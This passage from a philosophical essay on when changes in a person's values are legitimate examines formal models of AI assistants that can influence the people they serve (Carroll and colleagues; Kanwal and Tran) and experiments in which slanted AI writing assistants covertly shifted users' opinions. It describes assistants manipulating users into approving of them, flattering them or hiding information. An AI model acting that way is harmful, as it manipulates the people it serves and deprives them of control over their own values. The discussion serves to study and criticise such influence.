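This ends the regress, but it also means that if parents teach a girl that women should obey their husbands, and this becomes part of her core, the value is authentically hers. Noggle grants that a different upbringing might have produced a better self, but not a more authentic one. Wald can't accept this and turns to the philosopher Diana Meyers, who treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. On her view, parents can undermine a daughter's autonomy by teaching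 her to distrust her own judgment, whatever values they teach her. This seems a better way to criticise an upbringing, because it doesn't depend on a self that existed before the upbringing.

Other philosophers have tried to explain how people could create themselves. As Callard describes the difficulty, if my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out who I already was, and if they don't, the change isn't my doing. She answers that a new value can depend on the self a person is working towards. This fits Daniel's case but doesn't help to identify manipulation, because the cult could say the same of Elsa.

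Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, describes Hana, a teenager who feels that her parents and community foisted her deepest values on her. She considers travelling or going to college, but she would use those same values to choose, and ignoring them seems no better. Mortimer proposes that a self partly consists of other people. Hana's values may then express a wider self that includes those who raised her, and she can make an authentic decision by thinking it through with friends and people she trusts. Talking to friends is good advice, but the theory needs some way to exclude certain people from the self, such as the members of Elsa's cult.

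### When the standards themselves have changed

Noggle also observes that authenticity is always relative to a particular set of attitudes. Beth's new values are alien relative to her old attitudes but authentic relative to her new ones. Wald concludes that the dean violated Beth's autonomy, but that the new Beth is, or can become, autonomous.

Knowing how a value was formed helps us judge whether the change was legitimate, because the standards the person had beforehand are a matter of historical fact. If we know that Beth was content and would have resisted, we know that the dean who had her brainwashed imposed the change on her. Her approval today doesn't count against this, because the brainwashers gave her the standards behind it.

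The same facts don't show what anyone should do now. Wald imagines that we find out what the dean did and offer to restore the old Beth with a mind-control ray. The new Beth would object as strongly as Ann would, and Wald thinks that overruling her might repeat the original wrong. That seems right if ten years have passed and she has built a life around her work, but it is less convincing the morning after the brainwashing. Wald grants that she may need time to exercise her judgment before she is fully autonomous, and until then the ray would destroy less. Even then, though, her objection would be the only opinion anyone could get from her.

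Knowing how a value was formed is much less help when the person's standards change slowly. Gandhi pays close attention to each murder pill and doesn't resist. The pills make him readier to kill, but they don't cloud his thinking, and he doesn't deceive himself about what they do. He meets all three of Christman's 1991 conditions at each step towards becoming a murderer. He would fail them if the question were whether the original Gandhi would have resisted when looking at all hundred pills together. Christman's conditions refer to the development of a desire, but they don't specify whether the person must judge it one stage at a time or as a whole, or which of their successive selves should judge it.

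## A formal test of whose endorsement should count

Christman's conditions leave open which of a person's successive selves should judge a change. We can compare the candidates by writing down how each self would rate every possible outcome, then working out what follows from trusting one self rather than another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do this for an AI assistant whose actions can change the person it serves. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. If its developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be content and approve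 of what it did, although the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

### The model

The usual mathematical model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the decision-maker acts, the world moves to another state, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function never changes, and the aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

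Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model the person is always in some "cognitive state", written θ (theta), and someone in a different cognitive state may score the same step differently. The assistant's actions can alter θ as well as the world. The model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- *A*, the actions open to the assistant
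- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the assistant's action
- *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s*′

Nobody can work out a score without choosing a θ, and the model leaves that choice open. One could score the fourth step by asking the person as they are at that step, as they were at the start or as they will be at the end. Over *n* steps, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, these choices give different totals:

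- initial self: Σ *R*(θ₀, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)
- self of each moment: Σ *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)
- final self: Σ *R*(θₙ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

The formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. Sometimes this makes no practical difference, because the same policy scores best whichever self does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach, including states that the assistant could bring about but never does.

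A change in θ isn't necessarily a change in values. Carroll and colleagues also include beliefs, emotions and even hunger in θ, because existing methods of learning what people want can't separate these from preferences.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob, in his natural state, dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step his assistant can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he scores being shown the videos at −100 and the assistant doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist he scores them at 100 and −100. The best policy is never to show the videos according to his natural scores and always to show them according to his changed scores, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

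In the table, the first number in each cell is the total if the assistant always shows Bob the videos, and the second is the total if it never does. No mixture of the two policies gives a higher total than the better one.

| Steps | Scored by the initial self | Scored by the self of each moment | Scored by the final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 or 10 | −100 or 10 | 100 or 10 |
| 2 | −200 or 20 | 0 or 20 | 200 or 20 |
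| 3 | −300 or 30 | 100 or 30 | 300 or 30 |
| 10 | −1,000 or 100 | 800 or 100 | 1,000 or 100 |

Bob's initial self always prefers no videos. If his final self does the scoring, the assistant should show them even when there is only one step, because watching them turns Bob from someone who would have hated it into someone who is glad of it. If each moment's self scores its own moment, the assistant should show the videos when there are three or more steps, but not when there are fewer. Always showing them totals −100 + 100(*n* − 1) over *n* steps, which exceeds the 10*n* from never showing them once *n* is more than about 2.2. Whether the assistant should make Bob a conspiracy theorist would therefore depend on how long it expects to serve him, which seems irrelevant to whether the change is legitimate.

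A stronger initial objection would only delay the flip. If the natural Bob scored the first exposure at -1,000 instead of -100, showing the videos would still score higher from the thirteenth step. A Bob who really minded might object more strongly the longer the period at stake. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. The natural Bob could exaggerate his score to outweigh the conspiracy theorist's, but the conspiracy theorist could do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop.

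Adding up scores from different selves also assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which was already a difficulty for Pettigrew's way of sharing authority between selves. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person at first scores an assistant doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. The influence turns them into someone who scores doing nothing at 25 and influencing them at 20. Both selves prefer doing nothing by five points, so the situation isn't ambiguous. But if each step is scored by the person's self at that step, doing nothing for ten steps totals 50, whereas influencing the person at every step except the last totals 185. An assistant maximising that total would act against the wishes of both selves to keep the person in the state in which they give higher scores.

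### Eight rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an assistant. Each amounts to a rule about whose endorsement counts. The table gives each objective's recommendation for ten steps with Bob, starting from his natural state.

| Objective | Whose endorsement counts | Show Bob the videos? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self, for that moment | Yes | Rewards creating selves that give high scores |
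| Final reward | The last self, for everything | Yes | Accepts any influence that wins approval by the end |
| Initial reward | The first self, for everything | No | Can lock in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The self the person would have been at each moment without the assistant | No | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, but only among policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | No | Excludes good influence along with bad |
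| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | No | Ignores harm that comes later |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct judge | Depends on the self chosen | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | No | Often permits only inaction |

Privileged reward includes idealised endorsement when the chosen judge is a better-informed version of the person. Most of the rules avoid showing Bob the videos, but some do so only because he starts out disliking the videos.

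Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first meets him. Under initial reward, the assistant should show him videos at every step and convert him back if he recovers, because only the preferences he had when they first met count. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the assistant has kept him convinced, he will probably say he wants to stay convinced.

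Carroll and colleagues use the cooking game Overcooked to describe a more ordinary kind of lock-in. They imagine a player who comes to enjoy a job more by doing it. At first the player cares only about serving finished dishes, but after putting one onion in a pot, the player would like serving dishes and adding onions equally. A robot guided by the player's initial preferences has reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when adding one would raise the score. An assistant that followed the same rule with Daniel, who at first found jazz dull, might have kept him away from concerts.

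Initial reward doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy in that life and come to hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there because his initial scores favour it, even though the poet he becomes scores every step −10. The assistant should do the same under natural shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

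Final reward applies the view that later endorsement is enough, so an assistant that follows it has reason to influence people into approving of what it did. The rule gives no weight to what people's earlier selves thought. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They compare it to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies, which can reward flattery or hiding information if these win the rater's approval.

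### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every self the person could become expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

expected total by θ's scores with the policy ≥ expected total by θ's scores with inaction, for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. Economists call this Pareto efficiency.

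The rule does permit some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant could talk Taylor into either. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore permits the assistant to steer Taylor towards either career, without determining which.

Bob's selves agree on much less. Showing him the videos once in ten steps lowers his natural self's total from 100 to −10, so that self vetoes it. Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself, and it is the only option that passes for Bob. Most changes that people argue about also divide the selves involved. Selves that nobody would want to consult also get a veto. If Gandhi's assistant had a supply of murder pills, one of the people Gandhi could become would be a murderous Gandhi, who could veto help with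 a peaceful campaign even if the assistant never gave anyone a pill.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if an assistant can do nothing that every self would welcome, its developers should ask whether to build it at all. That question is sensible for a product but would be strange to put to Daniel's friend, who also risked changing someone who had not yet asked to be changed.

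Passing the test wouldn't establish legitimacy either. Suppose the assistant gets Taylor into teaching by inventing a story about how often cooks lose fingers. If the scores concern only the career, all of Taylor's selves still prefer the result to staying stuck. Their agreement shows that Taylor benefited, but it doesn't remove the objection to the lie.

### The same numbers in a different story

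The most important example for legitimacy is Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

The numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the effects of the assistant's actions. Yet many people who would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging her is right, since it may be paternalistic. They argue that if Bob's natural self and Diana's energised self are the ones to respect, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right, because it must treat identical structures the same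 way.

The comparison is imperfect because Diana's change is one of mood or energy and may not involve her values at all. But a similar example can be given for values. Suppose the boy whose parents force him to practise the piano values practice at −100 until he comes to love the music, and at 100 afterwards. Suppose too that he loses interest whenever he stops practising. Someone could reasonably accept what his parents do and still condemn what the assistant does to Bob.

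A fuller account of what Bob and the boy care about might reveal a difference that their scores miss. Carroll and colleagues agree that more information could help but doubt that anyone could collect everything that matters. They also acknowledge that people in their model score actions but can't directly score being changed from one cognitive state into another. We therefore can't tell from Bob's −100 whether he merely dislikes the videos or also objects to becoming someone who likes them.

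Adding scores for the change itself would help interpret what Bob thought beforehand, but a converted Bob would presumably give his conversion a high score too. So even a complete record of what every self approves of might not be enough to tell which changes were legitimate without also knowing how those selves came to approve.

### A limit on how much influence can change someone

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) combines later endorsement with limits on influence. Kanwal and Tran think AI systems inevitably affect what people want, so the task is to govern that influence rather than eliminate it. Their model separates beliefs from preferences. A system should try to improve people's well-being, but only within several constraints.

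One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that at the end of the period the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened, compared with readily available alternatives. Alone, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob is delighted.

The constraint that might protect him is bounded influence. It compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention:

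distance at time *t* = *d*(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

Here *d* is some measure of how different two sets of preferences are. The distance must never exceed a limit δ, and the distances at all the steps must total no more than a budget *B*. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is a bigger change than δ allows, the system may not convert Bob, however much he would approve afterwards.

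The limit works well for Gandhi's pills. Suppose the baseline is a Gandhi who takes no pills, and each pill moves him one point away from that baseline. If δ is 5, he must stop after five pills, whatever the later Gandhis want. The original Gandhi would have chosen the same stopping point, and he doesn't need a friend to hold his possessions hostage to enforce it.

The budget works less well. Suppose *B* is 100 and Gandhi takes one pill per step for five steps, then stops. Those steps use 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and every later step uses another 5, even though he takes no more pills. The total reaches 100 at step 22 and exceeds the limit at step 23. Any lasting change of a fixed size, however small, would eventually exceed it. This is awkward for a rule about value change, because only lasting changes count as value changes.

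Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change as well. But their formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment, so it allows a sudden jump of five points if it allows five steps of one point. To limit speed, they would have to compare each step with the one before. The formula also uses expected preferences, so a system that tossed a coin to make Bob either a fervent believer or a fervent debunker might leave his expected position on a scale unchanged and count as having had no influence. They present the mathematics as a sketch and could repair both faults.

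The assumption that large changes need more restraint than small ones would be harder to repair. Daniel's friend helped change how he spends his evenings and what he listens to, while someone who used subliminal messages to make him slightly fonder of jazz might stay well within the limit. A cap on size is a useful precaution because it limits the damage an influence can do, but it doesn't identify which influences are legitimate.

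Another constraint in Kanwal and Tran's proposal comes closer. It forbids a system from increasing the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy videos mislead Bob, they break this rule whatever he later thinks of them, whereas piano practice needn't mislead the boy about anything. The rule can distinguish the two cases despite their identical scores because it depends on a fact about the influence, not on anyone's approval. It wouldn't rule out a video that changed Bob's values without telling him anything false.

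### Who sets the baseline

Several of these proposals depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Diana's trainer can do nothing by staying silent, but a video platform has to show something, so it has no obvious equivalent. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a system based on users' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is "somewhat arbitrary".

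The verdict can depend on the choice of comparison. Finley became obsessed with jazz because of a video platform's recommendations. One could compare this Finley with a Finley who had no video platform, one who saw only the most popular videos, or one who used a rival platform. If the rival would have produced the same obsession, then by the last comparison the platform had no influence on Finley, and each company could use the others' behaviour to excuse its own.

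Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They leave the choice of baseline, δ and *B* open because it involves value judgments. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In Sládeček's example of a community that may expel girls for wanting higher education, the effects of the custom would count as zero influence under such a baseline, while a teacher who told the girls about other careers would be using up the budget.

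Comparing a system with a human tutor avoids this problem, but some tutors indoctrinate their pupils, so the comparison would have to be with a good tutor. A good tutor is, among other things, one who influences pupils in acceptable ways. Whoever picks the tutor has therefore already decided much of what the test was supposed to determine.

A company has an interest in picking a lenient baseline for its own product. The person affected has a better claim to choose, but the natural Bob and the converted Bob would choose differently, which brings back the question of whose endorsement counts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This would take the decision away from the company. It also fits the way people already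 judge one another, since we let a teacher shape a pupil's interests far more than we let a salesman shape a customer's.

Negotiation works less well where an older influence has already shaped the negotiators. In the girls' community, the stakeholders include the parents who enforce the custom and the girls who endorse it because they grew up with it. Settling the standards before any AI system arrives would stop the system from producing agreement to its own influence, but it would not undo the agreement that years of living with the custom had already produced.

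## Whether the person can see the change happening

Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's burst of exercise had identical scores, so anyone who thinks the cases differ has to look at how the changes came about, including whether the person could see what was happening. The video platform never told Finley why it kept showing clips about jazz, and much of the unease about the case comes from suspecting that Finley didn't know.

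Observability is a person's ability to notice that one of their values is changing and what is changing it. This definition doesn't specify what must be visible, to whom, or when.

A person might see the change itself, its cause, or the aim of whoever is behind it. Finley almost certainly noticed the change, since they went from having no opinion of jazz to owning a shelf of books about it. They may also have guessed that the clips caused it. The company's aim of keeping people watching would have been harder to see. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, suggests that protecting people's autonomy requires them to know at least that someone is trying to influence them and towards what.

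Outsiders can often see a change that the person can't. An engineer with the records of a million viewers could tell that the clips made people like jazz more, while each viewer might think they had simply discovered it. Schmidt describes a political version of this worry, in which critics think nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and bans and so harder for citizens to control, individually or through democratic politics. Experts who observe these influences can help with democratic control, but they can't decide for Finley whether to keep watching.

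Timing matters too, since someone who notices a change only after ten years will probably judge it by their new values.

A person has to notice a change before they can endorse or resist it. If Finley doesn't know what the company did, their delight in jazz isn't approval of the company's methods, and we can't infer anything from their lack of complaint. Under Christman's 1991 conditions, we have to guess whether a person would have resisted a change they didn't notice, but someone who can see the change happening can tell us whether they object.

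### What a watchful person could notice

People who write about nudges often ask how visible an influence has to be. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, discusses a school that puts healthy food at eye level and early in the lunch queue, because students tend to take what they come to first. He compares this with a government that fights obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, each shown too briefly to notice. Even if such pictures work, most people find them far more disturbing than the lunch queue.

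The government could announce that it uses hidden pictures, just as the school could announce that it uses nudges. Bovens calls this type transparency, because people know what type of influence to expect. Since both cases can have it, type transparency can't explain why the pictures seem worse. The lunch queue also has what he calls token transparency, which means that a student can notice the particular arrangement on a given day, while no viewer can notice a particular hidden picture without special equipment.

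Bovens requires only that a watchful student could spot the nudge and object, not that students notice it. He thinks such techniques "work best in the dark", so a sign explaining the arrangement might make it less effective. Experts with equipment might catch a government that slipped in pictures promoting itself, but Bovens wants ordinary citizens to be able to catch it too, partly to protect the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them.

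Thaler and Sunstein use a different standard, Rawls's publicity principle, which allows a government to use only methods that it could defend openly to its citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, call this an insufficient safeguard and prefer to ask whether a nudge is transparent to the people it affects. They seem right, because a minister could defend the lunch queue well in a parliamentary debate that no student ever hears about. A government that had already shaped its citizens' values would also find its methods easier to defend to them. Thaler and Sunstein reject hidden pictures even when the government announces them, because nobody could monitor their use, so they apparently want more than publicity too.

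| Standard | What it requires | Lunch queue | Announced hidden pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual awareness | The person notices each influence | Passes only for those who notice | Fail |
| Token transparency in principle | A watchful person could notice each influence | Passes | Fail |
| Type transparency | People know what kinds of influence to expect | Passes if the school announces it | Pass |
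| Publicity principle | The influencer could defend the method openly | Passes if the school could defend it | Pass if the government could defend them |

All four standards concern the influence, but a person can see the influence without seeing the change in her values. Bovens doubts that a single nudge changes what anyone genuinely prefers, since a glutton who takes the carrots because they came first is still a glutton. Repeated nudges may change preferences, because people get used to the carrots, find that they like them or start to think of themselves as healthy eaters. A student could recognize the nudge every lunchtime and still not notice this slow change in herself.

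### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants that suggest the next few words are a good test of Bovens's standard because users can see every suggestion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

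People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The average shift in opinion was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes.

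Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose views matched it, 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views opposed it. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. If people notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it, someone whose views are gradually moving towards an influence may become less able to detect it. This is a conjecture, because the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

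Remembering what they used to believe may not help people notice that their views have changed. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before the task, and found that the assistant had affected even these answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. People whose memory of their earlier opinion shifts along with their current one will underestimate how much they have changed.

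For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after a similar task, while replaying their sessions to them. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped working out what to say and started considering whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another could see in retrospect that they had left their original neutral position, but didn't mind, because they could always have taken it back. In logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, Bhat and colleagues also found that seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted writing about it, even after they accounted for suggested text that people had accepted.

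The participants did check the sentences they saw, but the slant lay largely in which points came up, and checking a sentence doesn't reveal the points that were left out. One interviewee noticed how positive the suggestions were and distrusted them. The assistant therefore passes Bovens's test, since a watchful person could detect the slant, but that does little to protect people who don't notice it.

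Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later tested other topics and newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those with an assistant that favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggested words also shifted. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which had less effect than the suggestions did.

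The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The opinions of people who had an assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

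An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one point and the rest didn't move. Anyone who moved one point could reasonably think that writing an essay had helped them make up their mind, which does happen. The researchers could tell the difference only by using a control group, which people don't have when they examine changes in their own views.

These experiments show that people can see each sentence that is influencing them and still not notice the effect. They don't show that an assistant can change what people value for its own sake, because they all measured opinions shortly after the task, and opinions on fracking or standardised testing depend heavily on factual beliefs.

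### Whether warnings and disclosure help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". If the assistant influenced people because they hadn't noticed its slant, telling them about it should have protected them.

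Warnings have had some effect elsewhere. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People who first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued back more, and their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

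The warning isn't clearly a success for observability. It made people more resistant to a correction because of whose side ChatGPT seemed to be on, which is different from helping them see how ChatGPT was affecting them. ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was defending a view that most academic economists hold.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more encouraging results with a task that had right answers. Participants sorted images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with advice from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. A warning made them less likely to follow the mistakes, and less likely to keep making them after the advice stopped. Even with the warning, people who had the AI's advice made more errors than people working alone. The warning may have worked here, but not for views on the death penalty,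 because participants could check the advice by looking at the cells, and nobody can check a view on the death penalty that way.

It may help to describe an assistant's values rather than just warn that it is biased. In an experiment with 149 people in India and the United States, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an AI after seeing an overview of its values. But relying less on the AI may not be enough, because people in the standardised testing experiment changed their opinions without accepting any words from the AI.

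Experiments have tested Bovens's claim that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Most use defaults, where an option applies unless people choose another, and show some participants a message explaining the default. Michaelsen's review finds that the message rarely weakens the nudge. In one exception, 50% of people who knew about the default gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, compared with 62% of those who didn't. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than undisclosed ones. However, 88% of the results concerned defaults, only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online survey, and the advantage disappeared among studies with a group that received no nudge.

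Michaelsen points out that many participants who are told about a nudge never take in the disclosure. Others probably see the nudge and don't mind it. In two of the experiments he reviews, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and only about 60% did when a message pointed it out. In several others, half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message. The message can also act as a nudge itself, and in one study it had a bigger effect than the default it described. An influencer can therefore disclose everything without making the influence observable to the people it affects.

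### Changes that nobody notices

If a change in someone's values were legitimate only when they noticed it happening, many changes that seem acceptable would count as illegitimate. Suppose a woman moves from a town where neighbours drop in unannounced to a country where people arrange visits weeks ahead. Ten years later her sister turns up without warning, and she is surprised to feel annoyed. She has come to value her privacy without deciding to or noticing, but it would be odd to call the change illegitimate.

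Bovens's view of preferences supports this. He thinks a preference can be fully rational even if the person didn't acquire it autonomously, as long as it fits with the rest of what they want. He admits he is "slightly nervous" about applying this to nudges that push people against their existing preferences. The woman's case gives less reason to be nervous, because her neighbours were living as usual and had no plan for her. She could have noticed the difference at any time by thinking about how she used to live.

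The case looks different if the town council had a secret programme to make newcomers more reserved, and had asked her neighbours to turn her away politely whenever she called. She might end up with the same love of privacy, but she could complain that nobody had told her. People seem to expect more visibility when somebody is trying to change them. This is reasonable because a council with a plan, unlike an ordinary custom, can try something else if she keeps knocking on doors.

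Openness doesn't make an influence acceptable either. Elsa's cult could hand out a leaflet before every session explaining its drugs and their purpose. Its members could then see nearly everything about the change, as Gandhi can with his murder pills, but seeing it would hardly help them.

### What noticing is for

Being able to see the change therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets people respond. That explains why the woman who moved abroad has no complaint, since she could have responded if she had wanted to, and why a leaflet wouldn't excuse the cult.

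De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can sometimes resist a nudge without noticing it. A student who hates carrots will walk past them whether or not she realises they were placed first to encourage her to take them. But her dislike protects her only while it lasts, and an influence on her values could remove it. Once she starts to like carrots, none of her preferences will prompt her to object. So noticing an influence matters more when it changes someone's values than when it steers a single choice.

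Being able to see the influence also lets people hold influencers to account. Bovens wants citizens to be able to expose a government that oversteps its mandate, which matters even to citizens whom the government failed to influence. Some people would object to influence simply because it was hidden, even if they could easily have resisted it. Some philosophers use this covertness to define manipulation.

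A reasonable standard would be stricter on influencers than Bovens's, but it wouldn't require the person to actually be aware of the change. When someone is deliberately trying to change a person's values, an ordinarily attentive person should be able to discover the attempt and its aim while their old values still influence their judgment. When nobody is steering the change, it is enough that the person could notice it if they stopped to think. People wouldn't have to monitor themselves constantly in either case, which would be exhausting and, judging by the writing experiments, not very effective.

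Keeping a written record would help more than watchfulness. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. A record also stays the same when the writer's opinions change, whereas memory may shift with them. But it can only show people that their opinions have changed. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, some participants were told about the assistant's bias right after writing, and their opinions still stayed where the assistant had pushed them.

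## Whether the change can be stopped or undone

Once those participants knew about the bias, nobody stopped them from going back to their earlier opinions. People whose values are changing often find it reassuring to think that they could go back. A recruit may go to one more meeting because he thinks he can leave whenever he likes, but whether that should reassure him depends on what "can" means.

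Reversibility is a person's ability to slow, stop, redirect or undo a change in their values. It covers three abilities, and people often have one without the others: halting or redirecting the change while it is happening, getting their old values back afterwards, and still being able to want them back. Daniel could have stopped the change by staying at home on concert nights, but once he loved jazz he couldn't make himself find it dull again. Alice, the specialist who made herself addicted to heroin, wanted to lose the desire and couldn't. A murderous Gandhi with a pill that restores his old values could become a pacifist again within minutes, but he would never want to.

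When Ammann asks whether people can correct the course of a change, she means whether they have the ability to stop, which includes slowing, halting or redirecting the change if they choose to. She doesn't require that Daniel be able to recover his boredom, which would be an odd requirement. But "if they choose to" also involves part of the ability to want. The room where Elsa's cult met may have been unlocked, but if the drugs had removed her wish to leave by the third session, she still couldn't have corrected anything. Course-correction therefore requires that people can stop the change and might still want to, though Ammann requires this only until the process is over.

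Getting one's old values back can also mean two things. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that aren't permanent from changes that people can control. A cold, for example, goes away, but nobody can decide when. Pugh calls a change reversible in the "full-blooded" sense only if the person has some control over which state they are in. Finley's obsession with jazz might fade within a year, as obsessions often do. That would limit any harm, but it wouldn't give Finley control over whether the obsession lasted.

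### An antidote that nobody wants

Suppose a company offers its staff a pill that makes people care about their work more than anything else, starting overnight. The company also leaves a free antidote by the lifts, which restores a person's old values within an hour and has no side effects. A thousand employees take the pill, and a year later none of them has taken the antidote.

Some of the thousand people who took the pill had promised their families that they would take the antidote if they started missing their children's birthdays. They now miss the birthdays and mind so little that they never think of taking it. The managers say, truthfully, that everyone is free to go back and that nobody has wanted to, but for all thousand of them the change might as well be permanent. The full bowl of antidote is no evidence that the pill was good for them, because it would be full even if the pill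 had been bad for them.

The antidote still protects anyone on whom the pill works imperfectly. Suppose a weaker pill made people value work more but left their love for their children as strong as before. Some would feel torn and a few would take the antidote, so the others' decision not to take it would be some evidence that they endorsed the change. A wife could also ask her husband to take the antidote, and he might do so as a favour to her even if he didn't want his old values back. But having an antidote could do harm too, because people might take a pill they would have refused if they had thought its effects were permanent.

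The antidote is most useful to people who commit in advance to taking it. Suppose all thousand agree at the start to take it after 30 days and decide the next morning whether to resume the pill. If 600 resume and 400 don't, the bowl alone would never have helped those 400. A pill that wore off after a month would work just as well, as long as nobody could take another until the first had worn off completely.

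This arrangement may favour the old values. An employee who has just taken the antidote judges the past month by her old values, and may reject the change for that reason alone. But she knows more than she did when she first took the pill, because she remembers the month. The arrangement also wouldn't excuse a company that had put the pill in its employees' coffee. They could still complain that it had drugged them, even if the effects were reversed within hours.

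### A patient who decided with the device off

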